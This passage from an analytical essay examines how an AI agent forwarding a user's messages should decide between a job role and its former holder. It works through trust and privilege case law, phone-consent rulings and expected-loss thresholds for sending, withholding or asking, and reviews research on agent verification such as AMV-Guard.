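*W* covers only the harm from Omar not getting the message. An agent that acts on occupant intent also sends the message to Joan. If it is the headcount sheet, this does further harm, because the company's figures reach someone who no longer works there.

Whether information leaks depends partly on which address the agent uses. If it writes to Joan's old company address and the message bounces, nothing leaks and the agent learns at once that something has changed. If the mailbox still accepts mail but nobody reads it, nothing leaks, but the agent gets no warning. If the agent writes to Joan's private address, or finds her new one and uses that, the sheet leaves the company, so the extra diligence of finding her new address makes things worse when the message has role intent.

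Joan's new job matters just as much. If she had moved to another post in the same company, the June sheet would probably do no harm in her inbox. She saw the same kind of figures until May, she would still have to follow the company's rules, and the email would never leave its servers. She would probably also tell Amina to send the sheet to Omar, which would end the delay. The exception is a sheet that reveals something she should no longer know, such as cuts planned for her new department.

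If Joan had moved to a competitor, she would get a monthly report on which of her old company's teams are growing and which are shrinking. Six reports in a row could show that the company is building a sales force or winding down a product, though a single one might reveal little. If the agent uses her new work address, copies also sit on the competitor's servers, where she may not be able to delete them. Her old contract probably still obliges her to keep the company's secrets, but the people who wrote it may not have anticipated that the company would keep sending them to her. As with Omar and the treatment notes, the disclosure can't be undone once she has read the reports.

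Joan may be in an awkward position even if she is honest. If she reports the first sheet, her new employer may learn that she received it. If she quietly deletes each one, the agent keeps sending them to her instead of Omar. The company bears most of the loss in either case, although Amina instructed the agent.

*Feedback to public consultation*, one response to a European consultation on guidelines for reporting data breaches, also considered how far to trust the recipient. It proposed a separate example for data sent by mistake to a supplier whose contract has ended. The test was whether past dealings, evidence or assurances gave reason to trust the supplier to delete or return everything without delay. Although only a suggestion, the test fits this case well. The company has dealt with Joan for years and could reasonably trust her word, but it has no such assurance from her new employer.

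The treatment notes do less harm if Amina meant them for the office and they keep going to Joan. Joan has already read five months of them, and a competitor has no use for them. The main damage is that Omar doesn't arrange Amina's leave. Which recipient is risky therefore depends on the material. The headcount sheet is safe with Omar but risky with Joan at a competitor, and the reverse is true of Amina's account of how she is coping.

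### When withholding is the worse error

People tend to regard a wrong disclosure as worse than a late message, and for private notes they are usually right, because *D* is large and Omar can do his job without the notes. They are wrong when the office has to act on what a note contains, or when the message is an ordinary business paper that Omar may see anyway. The table applies this to five invented messages, with rough judgements of size.

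| Message | Omar gets it, but Amina meant Joan (*D*) | Omar does not get it, but Amina meant the role (*W*) | Added harm if it goes to Joan | Worse error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How Amina is coping, with nothing for the office to do | Large | Close to zero | Slight | Sending it to Omar |
| Headcount sheet, with Joan in another post at the company | Close to zero | A lost day | Slight | Withholding it, though little is at stake |
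| Headcount sheet, with Joan at a competitor | Close to zero | A lost day | Large, and growing each month | Sending it to Joan |
| Dates of a hospital stay, with a sick-pay form due soon | Moderate | Large if nobody notices in time | Slight | Withholding it |
| Warning that a new drug may cause blackouts, when Amina drives for work | Moderate to large | Very large, since people could die | Slight | Withholding it |

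The harm from delaying the same message can also change over time. A month before the sick-pay form is due, the agent can hold back the hospital dates for a day or two with almost no harm. On the last afternoon, the same delay could cost Amina her sick pay, even if Omar notices the gap the next morning.

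## How have law and organisations settled the same question?

Judges have been choosing between role intent and occupant intent for well over a century, mainly because people die, resign or lose their jobs before anyone has finished carrying out an instruction. A will may leave a decision to "my trustees", for example, and all of those trustees may be dead by the time it has to be made. Judges look first for evidence of what the person meant, and if that isn't enough, they may apply a default rule. Any default gives the wrong answer in some cases, so whoever chooses it has to decide which mistakes to accept.

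### Powers given to trustees

A trustee holds property for the benefit of other people. In 1909 James Paterson, a Scot, cancelled a gift of a fifth of the remainder of his estate to a Glasgow hospital. He appointed "two of my trustees", his sister Elizabeth and his lawyer John Mackechnie, to decide for him whether to restore the gift or choose similar charities. They agreed on a division in 1910, burned the document in 1914 and never agreed on another. After Elizabeth died, Mackechnie divided the money on his own.

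In *Goff and Others (Paterson's Trustees) v. Finlay and Others* (1918), the Court of Session held that he had no power to do so. When a power belongs to an office, whoever holds the office may use it. In an earlier Scottish case, a woman had left it to her trustees to choose which Glasgow charities would get her money, and the court let a trustee who joined later make the choice. But three of the four appeal judges in *Goff* thought that Paterson had picked Elizabeth and the lawyer as individuals. Lord Guthrie pointed out that Elizabeth knew which causes her brother cared about, while the lawyer knew how to put his wishes into effect. Lord Dundas added that the pair could not have brought in anyone else to use the power.

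As a result, this money went to Paterson's nephew instead of charity, as if Paterson had left no instructions about it. Lord Salvesen dissented. He found the wording consistent with either reading, so he asked which result Paterson would have preferred, and concluded that Paterson would rather have let the survivor decide than have the gift fail. This is close to weighing *D* against *W*, and it seems the better method for an agent when the words fit both readings. Lord Guthrie thought Paterson's words fit only one, and said he couldn't conceive of a clearer case of joint confidence.

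Using a name or a title in a document doesn't prove whether the writer meant the occupant or the role. The first judge to hear Paterson's case cited an English ruling that surviving trustees could use a power of sale even if the will had listed the trustees by name. In *In re the Estate of Palmquist*, a woman's will made the pastor of her church an executor without giving the pastor's name, and an American court decided that she meant the pastor she knew when she signed it, "not a successor designee". Her other executors were a nephew and a lawyer in whom she had expressed great confidence, so the court inferred that she wanted people she knew and trusted. If she had wanted her church to have a say, whoever led it, the court's reading defeated her wish.

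That case is the closest match to Amina's treatment notes, because a job title stood for a particular person. The court's method would also work for an agent. If Amina had asked it to keep "my sister, my oldest friend and the head of HR" informed about her treatment, the rest of the list would suggest she meant Joan.

The type of decision matters too. In *Bailey v. Burges* (1873), the Rhode Island Supreme Court considered a textbook rule that court-appointed trustees do not inherit special discretionary powers unless those powers belong to the office. It observed that most of the cases behind the rule concerned powers to choose who would benefit from a trust. The distinction makes sense because any competent successor can sell a house and invest the proceeds, but choosing which cousin most needs the money may take someone who knows the family.

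Even so, a power can involve a lot of judgement and still belong to the office. In *Sells v. Delgado* (Massachusetts, 1904), a trustee appointed by the probate court took over the original trustees' power to decide whether to divide up an estate. One of the two original trustees had died and neither had ever taken up the post, so the opposite ruling might have left nobody able to decide.

Courts can accept an unfamiliar successor more easily because they supervise the office. *Fiduciary Powers* (Cullity, 1976) explains that a trustee must consider everything relevant to a decision and may not decide arbitrarily. Someone who holds a power personally generally must not use it for an improper purpose, but otherwise answers to nobody. Amina's company can similarly set rules for how its head of HR handles sick-leave forms, and those rules will apply to Omar as they did to Joan, but the company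 can't make Omar a good friend to Amina.

The same doubt arises when a legislature gives a task to "a judge", because it may mean the court or the individual. Lawyers call someone chosen as an individual a *persona designata*. In 1985 the High Court of Australia split three to two over a law that let judges approve phone taps. The majority reasoned that a judicial task probably belongs to the judge as a judge, while a purely administrative task probably belongs to the judge as an individual.

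Canada's Supreme Court had already lost patience with such distinctions by 1978, when it adopted a default under which a judge acts in an official capacity unless the statute expressly provides otherwise. This spares the courts a lot of interpretation, but it gives the wrong result when the legislature meant the judge as an individual and forgot to say so. That mistake is tolerable because the legislature can amend the law.

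### Legal advice after a change of management

Attorney-client privilege is a client's right to refuse to disclose confidential conversations with a lawyer. A company has this right too, but people must exercise it on the company's behalf. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Weintraub* (1985) concerned a Chicago commodities brokerage whose officers and employees were suspected of taking customers' money. A regulator questioned the brokerage's former lawyer, Gary Weintraub, who refused to answer 23 questions, citing the company's privilege. The regulator then asked the company's bankruptcy trustee to waive the privilege, and he did. The company's remaining director objected.

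Both sides agreed that new managers of a solvent company take control of its attorney-client privilege, including for conversations their predecessors had with the company's lawyers, and that the old managers can't overrule them. The Court gave a bankruptcy trustee the same control, because managers who had stolen from the company could otherwise use the privilege to hide the theft.

The rule may make managers less frank with the company's lawyers. The Court accepted this, noting that managers of solvent companies already risk having their successors waive the privilege. Managers who seek legal advice on their own behalf still keep the privilege for that advice.

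*The Weintraub Principle* (2018), a law review article, argues for extending the rule to government, so that an official could revoke a claim of privilege that a predecessor made on the government's behalf. The article calls the question novel, so the extension is a proposal rather than settled law.

In *Moeller v. Superior Court* (1997), the California Supreme Court looked more closely at the line between an office and the person who holds it. Sanwa Bank had been the trustee of a family trust that owned part of a polluted industrial site in Los Angeles. The clean-up and the lawsuits over it used up the trust's assets. Sanwa resigned, and Roger Moeller, the founders' son, took over as trustee. When Sanwa asked the trust to pay its expenses, Moeller asked to see the bank's papers, including those about legal services. The bank withheld many of them as privileged.

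The court ruled for Moeller by four votes to three. It reasoned that a trustee's powers belong to whoever holds the office, and that the current trustee needs the legal files to run the trust. The majority used an invented example to show how the bank's position would harm a trust's beneficiaries. A visitor slips on a trust's land and sues. Trustee A hires a lawyer, and then B replaces A. If A kept the privilege and gave B the file, that would count as disclosure to an outsider, so the visitor could demand to see it too. If A withheld the file, B would have to spend the trust's money on a second lawyer to repeat the first one's work.

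The bank argued that trustees would stop speaking openly to their lawyers if a successor could read everything. The majority replied that trustees must act solely for the beneficiaries and that professional trustees charge for taking on such burdens. Under its ruling, a trustee who fears a misconduct claim may still be able to keep legal advice private by hiring a separate lawyer and paying from personal funds.

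Justice Chin, for the three dissenters, thought this distinction would not work in practice. Trustees often ask how to run a trust because they want to avoid being sued for running it badly, so the same advice serves both purposes. He predicted that professional trustees would hire "shadow counsel" for anything sensitive and raise their fees to pay for it. He also pointed out that nobody had shown that successors were struggling without their predecessors' privileged papers.

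His objection also applies to the treatment notes, because Amina could want Joan's sympathy and the HR office's help in the same paragraph. A later California decision requires the person who wants secrecy to separate the two. According to the law firm Severson & Werson, the court held that a former trustee must have taken steps to separate personal advice from trust advice when receiving it, and cannot just call it personal afterwards. That rule is reasonable for a bank with a legal department, but it would be harsh on Amina, who had no reason in January to think she would ever need to separate Joan's job from Joan's friendship.

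When a client dies, the privilege for the two kinds of advice can pass to different people. The California Law Revision Commission, which advises the state on legal reform, explains that the privilege normally passes to the personal representative who administers the estate. But if the client was a trustee, the successor trustee holds the privilege for advice about running the trust. After Joan's departure, the leave dates in Amina's notes could likewise go to Omar and the personal news to Joan.

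In *Moeller*, the California Supreme Court treated the current trustee as the client, because under the state's law only a person can be a client, and an office isn't a person. The legal news site JD Supra summarises the case less carefully, saying that the client is the office of trustee. Role intent likewise has to lead to a particular person, so the agent has to find out who "the head of HR" is each time it sends something.

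These cases show that an agent shouldn't take confidentiality as proof that information was meant for the occupant rather than the role. Control of a company's conversations with its lawyers passes to the next manager, even though they are among the most confidential business records. The agent should look instead at the capacity in which someone shared the information, much as contextual integrity would suggest.

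Amina's position differs from a trustee's, though. In *Moeller*, the successor gained access to what the former trustee had told a lawyer. The argument that trustees accept the risk of disclosure when they take the job doesn't apply to Amina, who is an employee who told someone about her illness. The privilege cases therefore support sending Omar what his job requires, but they are weaker grounds for sending him everything Joan used to receive.

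### Consent to call a phone number

A telephone number, like a job title, can stay the same while its holder changes. US law requires the consent of the "called party" for most automated calls to mobile phones. Two customers gave mobile numbers to AT&T so it could reach them. At least three years later, a debt collector began calling those numbers about the customers' unpaid bills, but by then they belonged to Teresa Soppet and Loidy Tang. The collector's machine called Soppet's number 18 times and Tang's 29 times.

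In *Soppet v. Enhanced Recovery Company* (2012), a debt collector argued that the "called party" was the person it was trying to reach. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held instead that the phrase means the current subscriber, and that a customer's consent lapses when someone else gets the number. The court relied mainly on the statute's wording, because elsewhere the statute clearly uses the same phrase for the person who now pays for the line.

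Chief Judge Easterbrook also compared the calls to a car loan. A borrower agrees that the bank may enter his garage and take the car if he falls behind, and then he sells the house. The bank may still enter the garage where he now keeps the car, but not the one at his old address, because he had no authority to give permission for anyone else's property.

Under the decision, a company may have to pay for an honest mistake. The statute sets damages of at least $500 for each violation, so the 18 calls to Soppet could cost the collector $9,000 if all of them broke the law. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2014) describes a similar ruling against the bank Wells Fargo by another federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit. The bank had called a number listed by a former customer, not knowing that it had passed to the Breslow family, whose young son was using it.

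The debt collector in Soppet's case warned that this reading would make debt collection more expensive and eventually raise prices for everyone. The Seventh Circuit answered that Congress could change the law, and might have meant it to protect people who receive recycled numbers. It also suggested ways to check first, such as having a person make the first call or looking up the number's current subscriber.

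In the terms used for Amina's agent, the collector had occupant intent but used a machine that followed the label. Easterbrook remarked that a human caller would have realised the number had changed hands, whereas the machine kept dialling until someone stopped it. An agent that keeps sending Amina's personal news to "the head of HR" after Joan leaves makes much the same mistake every month.

The comparison has limits. The law protects Soppet, as the recipient, from calls she didn't consent to. Amina is the sender, and she needs protection from a reader she didn't choose, while Omar may not mind getting the note at all. In both cases, though, permission given for one holder doesn't automatically cover the next. Amina let her agent tell Joan about her illness, but the agent can't use the staff directory to extend that permission to Omar.

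### Who takes over a departing employee's AI agent

Companies now have to decide what happens to the AI agents that employees build and then leave behind. Microsoft (2025) notified its business customers that administrators would be able to transfer ownership of shared agents made with its Copilot tools, especially when staff move or leave. It planned to finish the rollout by late November 2025. The new owner can edit or delete the agent and gets any files uploaded to it. The previous owner loses all access, including read access.

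An administrator has to choose the transfer and name the new owner, but then everything passes with the role. This makes sense for an agent that answers questions about holiday policy, because the company needs someone to maintain it and a former employee shouldn't keep the files. The drawback is that personal material may also pass to the new owner.

Suppose Joan had built a shared agent to help with absence requests and uploaded some of Amina's notes to it. If an administrator gives that agent to Omar, he gets the notes too, even if Amina's own agent correctly understood that they were only for Joan. In *Moeller*, the bank could ask a court to separate personal papers from trust papers, but Microsoft's notice describes no such step. It lists no compliance concerns and leaves customers to review the change.

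### What Amina's agent can borrow

The legal rules suggest that the agent should start with the purpose of each message. Powers needed to do a job usually pass to the next holder, while tasks given out of personal trust usually stay with the person chosen. Applied to Amina's instructions, they would give these results:

| What Amina wanted | Closest legal rule | Recipient | Mistake the rule accepts |
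|---|---|---|---|
| HR to have the headcount figures | A power that belongs to an office | Omar | Joan gets nothing, even if Amina had a private reason to include her |
| HR to arrange her sick leave | Legal advice about running a trust | Omar | Amina may share less if she knows that any successor can read it |
| A trusted colleague to know how she is | The pastor chosen as executor | Joan | Omar hears nothing, even if Amina would have liked him to know |

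The agent still has to work out which of these Amina wanted. When it can't, it needs a default, and the most common meaning isn't always the best choice. Suppose that principals meant 70 out of 100 doubtful notes for whoever holds the role and 30 for the former holder, and that each note wrongly sent to a successor does 10 units of harm, while each one wrongly withheld does 1. Sending all 100 to the successors would do 300 units of harm, and withholding them all would do 70. Withholding is therefore the better default, even though most of the notes were meant for whoever holds the role. If both mistakes did 1 unit of harm, sending would be better, because it would do 30 units of harm and withholding would do 70.

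Defaults can also encourage people to be clearer, but only if they know the rule. A trustee who knows about *Moeller* can hire a separate lawyer, and a legislature that knows the Canadian rule can specify that it means an individual. Paterson's solicitor prepared the document that gave the power to Elizabeth and Mackechnie, and one of the judges thought it significant that that document didn't mention a survivor when Paterson's main trust deed did. Amina was giving her agent a quick instruction, so the agent can't read anything similar into her failure to say "Joan".

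Courts also decide after a dispute arises, and they hear both sides. Nobody could spend Paterson's money while the claimants argued over it, and Sanwa Bank kept its papers while its appeal was pending. A California judge can sometimes examine part of the disputed information in private before ruling. A higher court can correct a lower court's mistake, as happened in *Weintraub*. Amina's agent has to act at the end of June without hearing from Joan or Omar. If it wrongly sends Omar the note, he will probably have read it before anyone can object. A default that works well in court may therefore be too risky for an agent to follow without checking.

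Even with those advantages, the judges split three to one in Paterson's case and four to three in *Moeller*. Disputes that reach an appeal court are unusually hard, so most instructions are probably easier to read. But when an instruction fits both readings, an agent that feels certain after reading one sentence is probably overconfident.

The agent has an advantage over the judges in Edinburgh because it can ask Amina what she wants, unless she is too ill to answer. Paterson was dead, so the judges could only infer what he had wanted from the documents he left.

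## How sure should the agent be before it acts without confirmation?

At the end of June, Amina's agent can send the note to Omar, withhold it from him, or ask Amina whom she meant. The agent calculates each option's expected loss by multiplying the harm of each possible mistake by its probability, and should choose the option with the lowest expected loss. The calculation needs only *q*, *D*, *W* and *k*, with the three losses measured on the same scale.

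### Sending or withholding

Suppose for now that the agent can't ask. If it sends the note to Omar, it makes a mistake only if Amina meant Joan. The chance of that is 1 − *q* and the harm is *D*, so the expected loss is (1 − *q*)*D*. If it withholds the note, it makes a mistake only if Amina meant whoever holds the post, and the expected loss is *qW*. Sending is at least as good as withholding when

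(1 − *q*)*D* ≤ *qW*

Moving the terms with *q* to one side gives *D* ≤ *q*(*D* + *W*), and therefore

*q* ≥ *D*/(*D* + *W*)

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the agent should send once it is at least 50 per cent sure that the user meant the role. If *D* is nine times *W*, it should be at least 90 per cent sure.

The same formula covers any choice between acting and holding back. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, apply it to a student who has passed none of nine courses and may drop out. They assign a loss of 100 to unnecessary support and 1,000 to failing to prevent a dropout, so the college should step in once the chance of a dropout reaches 100/1,100, or about 9 per cent. With Amina's notes, acting wrongly is worse than wrongly holding back, so the threshold is high.

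### When a question is worth its cost

Now suppose Amina will answer reliably if the agent asks, and that asking causes a total loss of *k*. An agent that asks will deliver the note correctly, so its expected loss is *k* for any value of *q*.

Sending without asking is at least as good as asking when (1 − *q*)*D* ≤ *k*, which gives

*q* ≥ 1 − *k*/*D*

Withholding without asking is at least as good as asking when *qW* ≤ *k*, which gives

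*q* ≤ *k*/*W*

Between those two values the agent should ask. There is only something between them if *k*/*W* is smaller than 1 − *k*/*D*, which works out as

*k* < *DW*/(*D* + *W*)

The right-hand side is the expected loss when *q* equals *D*/(*D* + *W*). At that point sending and withholding are equally bad, so an answer helps the agent most. If asking adds more loss than an answer would prevent even there, asking is never worthwhile, and the agent should go back to the rule for sending or withholding.

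Two cases show how much the results can differ. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured these harms. In both cases *W* is 10 and *k* is 1.

| | Treatment notes | Headcount sheet |
|---|---|---|
| *D* | 1,000 | 2 |
| Send without asking if *q* is at least | 0.999 | 0.5 |
| Withhold without asking if *q* is at most | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Threshold for sending if the agent can't ask | 0.990 | 0.167 |
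| Asking is never worthwhile unless *k* is below | 9.9 | 1.67 |

An agent that is 95 per cent sure of role intent in both cases should send the sheet without asking, but ask before sending the notes. Sending the sheet has an expected loss of 0.05 × 2 = 0.1, which is less than the loss of 1 from asking. Sending the notes has an expected loss of 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, and withholding them has an expected loss of 9.5, so asking is better than either.

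When asking is worthwhile, an agent that is fairly sure of role intent is choosing between sending now and sending after Amina replies, so the threshold for sending without asking, 1 − *k*/*D*, does not include *W*, the harm of never sending. Urgency lowers this threshold by raising *k*, because waiting for the answer does more harm. If Amina is in hospital and *k* for the treatment notes rises from 1 to 5, the agent should send when *q* is above 0.995, withhold when it is below 0.5, and ask in between. If *k* rises to 12, asking is no longer worthwhile, and the agent should send if *q* is at least 0.990 and otherwise withhold.

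### When holding a message beats both deliveries

So far, we have assumed that withholding does no harm if Amina meant Joan. But an agent that doesn't write to Omar can either send the note to Joan or send nothing, and these have different consequences. Let *X* be the extra harm when material meant for the role reaches the former holder, and *V* the loss when material meant for the former holder is delayed.

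| Action | Loss if Amina meant the role | Loss if Amina meant Joan | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send to Omar | 0 | *D* | (1 − *q*)*D* |
| Send to Joan | *W* + *X* | 0 | *q*(*W* + *X*) |
| Hold | *W* | *V* | *qW* + (1 − *q*)*V* |

Holding is better than sending to Joan when *q* is above *V*/(*V* + *X*). If *V* is smaller than *D*, holding is also better than sending to Omar when *q* is below (*D* − *V*)/(*D* − *V* + *W*). Some values of *q* meet both conditions if *VW* is less than (*D* − *V*)*X*, which happens when each possible reader could do serious harm and the delay matters little.

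Suppose Joan has joined a competitor, and Amina's latest note describes both her treatment and a confidential project that someone must take over while she is away. Let *D* be 1,000, *W* 10, *X* 200 and *V* 5. If the agent thinks the two readings are equally likely, sending the note to Omar has an expected loss of 500, sending it to Joan 105, and holding it 7.5. Holding it has a lower expected loss than either delivery for any *q* between about 0.02 and 0.99.

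An ordinary treatment note is different, because Joan has already read five months of them and *X* is small. If *X* is 1, sending the note to Joan at even odds has an expected loss of 5.5, which is better than holding it.

If Amina can answer at a cost of 1, asking is better than withholding the project note at every value of *q*, because withholding always costs at least 5. The earlier rule let the agent withhold without asking when *q* was below 0.1. When withholding also harms Joan, the agent should ask over a wider range of *q*.

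### Where the rule comes from

C. K. Chow worked out when a machine that reads printed characters should decline to identify one, since some are too worn or smudged to read. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) minimised the expected loss, using weights fixed in advance for the consequences of each decision. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) gave the best rule for rejecting a character and showed how the error rate depends on the share of characters rejected.

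*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states Chow's rule for two classes. If a mistake costs 1 and a rejection costs *c*, the machine should choose the first class when that class's probability is above 1 − *c*, choose the second when it is below *c*, and otherwise reject. This is the rule for Amina's agent with *D* and *W* both equal to 1 and *k* equal to *c*. The paper also points out that the machine doesn't need an exact probability. If *c* is 0.2, any probability above 0.8 leads to the same choice, whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. This helps with the headcount sheet, where "more likely than not" is precise enough, but it helps less with the treatment notes, where the agent has to tell 0.998 from 0.9995.

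An answer is worth asking for only if it could change what the agent does, an idea that goes back to Ronald Howard's 1966 work on the value of information. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, prove that an agent that ignores how an answer could change its action will never check anything. Suppose the agent will send the note whatever answer it gets. A reassuring answer would lower its estimate of the risk and a worrying one would raise it, but these changes cancel out on average. The expected loss from sending therefore stays the same, and the effort of asking is wasted.

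*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied the same reasoning to LookOut, a Microsoft program that offered to make calendar appointments from email. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted an appointment, then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in its best guess. Horvitz plotted the expected value of each option against that probability as a straight line. The best option changes at two points where the lines cross. LookOut should do nothing below the first threshold, ask between the two, and act above the second. These thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted calendar window does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so LookOut should be surer before opening one. Failing to help does more harm when the user is in a hurry, so LookOut should act at a lower probability.

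When LookOut guessed wrong, it opened an unwanted window on the user's own screen, which the user could close. Amina's agent writes to other people, so *D* can be hundreds of times larger relative to *k*.

### When the answer may be wrong

The formulas above assume that checking gives a reliable answer. Wang and colleagues consider checks that can be wrong, in agents that act on facts stored in earlier sessions. In their example, an agent has a shipping address that the user gave it sixty days ago, with a recorded confidence of 0.72. It should use the address without confirmation for routine printed documents. For something valuable, it should confirm the address first, or decline if it can't, because a mistake would do more harm.

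They prove that as the stakes rise, the best decision can change twice. At low stakes the agent should proceed, because the burden of checking outweighs the benefit. At higher stakes it should verify. If the check is imperfect, then at still higher stakes it should abstain without verifying, because even a reassuring result would leave too much risk.

To illustrate the last step with invented numbers, suppose the agent is 90 per cent sure that Amina meant the role, abstaining costs 10, and the agent can run a check that costs 1 and gives the right answer nine times out of ten. The check might be asking a colleague who knows Amina fairly well. It will confirm that she meant the role in 82 per cent of cases, and after a confirmation the chance that she meant Joan falls from 10 per cent to about 1.2 per cent.

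- If *D* is below about 31, the agent should send without checking.
- If *D* is between about 31 and 720, it should check, and send only if the colleague confirms.
- If *D* is above 720, it should abstain without checking.

With *D* at 1,000, sending has an expected loss of about 12 even after a confirmation, compared with 10 for abstaining. The agent would abstain whatever the colleague said, so asking has no value. The rule for sending or withholding also implies that the agent should abstain, because the confirmation raises *q* to 0.988, below the threshold of 0.990.

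A perfectly reliable check avoids this problem. It remains worthwhile however high the stakes are, as long as the burden of checking is smaller than the losses it prevents from needless abstention, which are 9 with these numbers. As the stakes rise, the need for checking can therefore grow and then drop to nothing, depending on how reliable the available check is.

An agent can sometimes get past the limit by combining checks. If a second, equally reliable colleague independently confirms too, the chance that Amina meant Joan falls to about 0.14 per cent, and sending has an expected loss of about 1.4. Asking one colleague, then the other if the first confirms, has an expected loss of about 5.5, compared with 10 for abstaining at once. An agent that values only one question at a time would miss this, because the first answer alone would not change its decision. Wang and colleagues let their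 system look two checks ahead for this reason, which raised the share of safe actions it carried out on their development data from 17 to 100 per cent. The gain depends on the checks being independent, and is smaller if both colleagues are repeating the same office rumour.

The one difference between the two sets of formulas is that Wang and colleagues penalize abstaining equally whether or not the action would have been safe, while *W* applies only if Amina meant the role. This hardly matters when *q* is high.

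### What happened in ToolSandbox

Wang and colleagues built this reasoning into AMV-Guard, a program that stands between an agent's plan and its execution. It lists the facts that a proposed action depends on, estimates the chance that each is wrong, and decides whether to check any of them, go ahead or abstain. They tested it in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment where agents send messages and change phone settings. After an agent had stored some facts, the researchers secretly changed the environment in most cases, for example by altering a contact's details, and sometimes made the checks unreliable or unavailable. Their main results, with the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, were:

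| Policy | Harmful actions let through | Cases with an approved action | Average cost of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 66.67% | 100% | 0 |
| Run every check | 23.67% | 62.67% | 1.976 |
| Choose the checks in advance | 0% | 38.83% | 1.843 |
| AMV-Guard | 0% | 44.17% | 1.219 |

Running every check was not enough, because that policy didn't account for the risk that remained after unreliable results. AMV-Guard let no harmful action through, and choosing each check based on the last result cut the cost by a third compared with choosing the checks in advance.

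It also approved an action in fewer than half of the cases, mostly because two-thirds of the proposed actions were unsafe. AMV-Guard let through all the others, so it did not prevent harm by blocking safe actions. An agent handling ordinary office mail would meet far fewer unsafe cases, so we can't tell from these results how often it would bother its principal needlessly.

The 0 per cent figure also leaves out the kind of mistake Amina's agent is most likely to make. It covers only cases where the original plan was sound and a stored fact might be out of date. Amina's agent could confirm that Omar's address is current and still be wrong that she meant Omar. The researchers excluded 40 of the 640 test cases because the agent had misunderstood the task or chosen the wrong action. When they included those cases and counted harm of every kind, the rate was 7.03 per cent.

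The perfect score did not carry over to AppWorld, another simulated environment. There the researchers used only the decision rule, recalibrated on some of the new tasks. It let through harmful actions in 7.89 per cent of cases and carried out only 71 per cent of the safe ones. A policy that always acted did harm in 18.95 per cent of cases, so the rule helped, but by much less than before.

A further experiment supports the central claim that the stakes should determine how much an agent checks. It varied only the size of the loss, keeping the proposed action and the evidence fixed. AMV-Guard checked none of the low-loss cases, 15.8 per cent of the medium ones and 62.8 per cent of the high ones. In the high-loss cases it let through no harmful actions, while a version that ignored the loss let them through 64.2 per cent of the time. But at the medium level, both versions let through 64.2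 per cent. If the agent puts *D* slightly too low for a harmful message, it can let the message through in the same way.

### When one action suits every reading

Sometimes the agent doesn't need to know what Amina meant. From January to May both readings led to Joan, so a question would have been pointless. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a rule. The agent lists every reading of the request that the evidence allows and works out which actions would be acceptable under each. If any action is acceptable under all of them, the agent should take it. If each reading has an acceptable action but none is shared, it should ask. If nothing can satisfy the request, asking what the person prefers won't help, and the agent should propose the smallest permitted change to the request. In one of the paper's examples, a group is choosing an apartment and the agent doesn't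 know how they rank two of the options. If the same apartment comes out best either way, the agent can go ahead without asking.

The rule can still apply after a handover. Suppose Amina's whole team, Omar and Joan already know that she will be away in the second week of July, and the only news is that she will be back on Thursday instead of Friday. The agent can send that update to both Omar and Joan, whichever of them she meant. No way of sending the full note about her treatment is acceptable under both readings, so the agent should ask.

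This rule needs no probabilities, so even a badly calibrated agent can follow it. But it treats a remote possibility the same as a likely one. Amina could conceivably have meant the headcount sheet for Joan personally, perhaps because Joan was helping her with a research project. If the agent counts that reading, and sending the sheet to both Joan and Omar isn't acceptable, it has to ask about a document that almost certainly belongs with Omar. To avoid this, it has to exclude readings that are too unlikely to matter, which means deciding again how sure it should be. A sensible agent would look for a shared action first and use the threshold if it finds none.

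Li and colleagues tested several models on 4,320 tasks for which the right decision could be computed exactly. The tasks came in pairs that looked alike, but one called for action and the other for a question or a change to the request. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in 92.57 per cent of tasks, but got both tasks right in only 85.56 per cent of pairs. Both it and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 were better at noticing uncertainty than at recognising when it did not affect the right decision. Of GPT-6 Astra's 321 errors, 303 were on tasks where it could simply have acted, as were 468 of Claude Sonnet 5's 551.

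Clearer instructions raised GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on a subset of the tasks, from 92.59 to 94.58 per cent when the prompt specified exactly what an answer had to contain, and to 97.59 per cent when the model also had to show its evidence, for example by writing out a suitable action under each reading. Amina's agent could do something similar by writing down the recipient under role intent and under occupant intent before deciding whether to ask.

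Each of the tasks has only one source of uncertainty, and Li and colleagues don't say how to prioritize when there are several. But Amina's agent may be unsure whom she meant, whether Joan's new address is private, and whether company rules allow the message to be sent externally.

### What if *D* is a guess?

The agent has to estimate *D* from a note and whatever it knows about Omar, Joan and the company. It could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. With *k* at 1, the threshold for sending without asking is 0.99 if *D* is 100, 0.999 if *D* is 1,000 and 0.9999 if *D* is 10,000.

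Underestimating *D* can do more harm than overestimating it. Suppose that *q* is 0.995. If the true *D* is 100 and the agent thinks it is 1,000, it asks and loses 1, when sending would have lost 0.5 on average. If the true *D* is 1,000 and the agent thinks it is 100, it sends at an expected loss of 5, when asking would have lost 1. As long as the agent responds to an overestimate by asking, it wastes at most *k* on a message it should have sent, but the loss from an underestimate has no such limit. The agent should therefore lean towards a high estimate when Amina is easy to reach.

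That advice is weaker when she can't reply. An agent with an inflated *D* and nobody to ask will withhold the information, and Omar may never learn that she needs leave.

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) limits how often the system declines to decide, so nobody has to estimate how bad each mistake would be. Amina could likewise let her agent ask two questions a month, about the messages it is least sure of. This would keep her from getting too many questions, but those messages may be trivial. The agent could use both questions on headcount sheets and then send a psychiatric report without asking, at 97 per cent confidence.

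Sometimes the agent can't estimate one of the costs even roughly, perhaps because it can't open the note's attachment. Yamin and colleagues point out that if either cost is missing, the agent has no threshold to compare the probability with, so no action is justified. In their tests, the correct response was to give a probability, name the missing cost and make no decision. For Amina's agent, that means asking her what is in the attachment as well as whom it is for.

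### Does the agent's 99.9 per cent mean 99.9 per cent?

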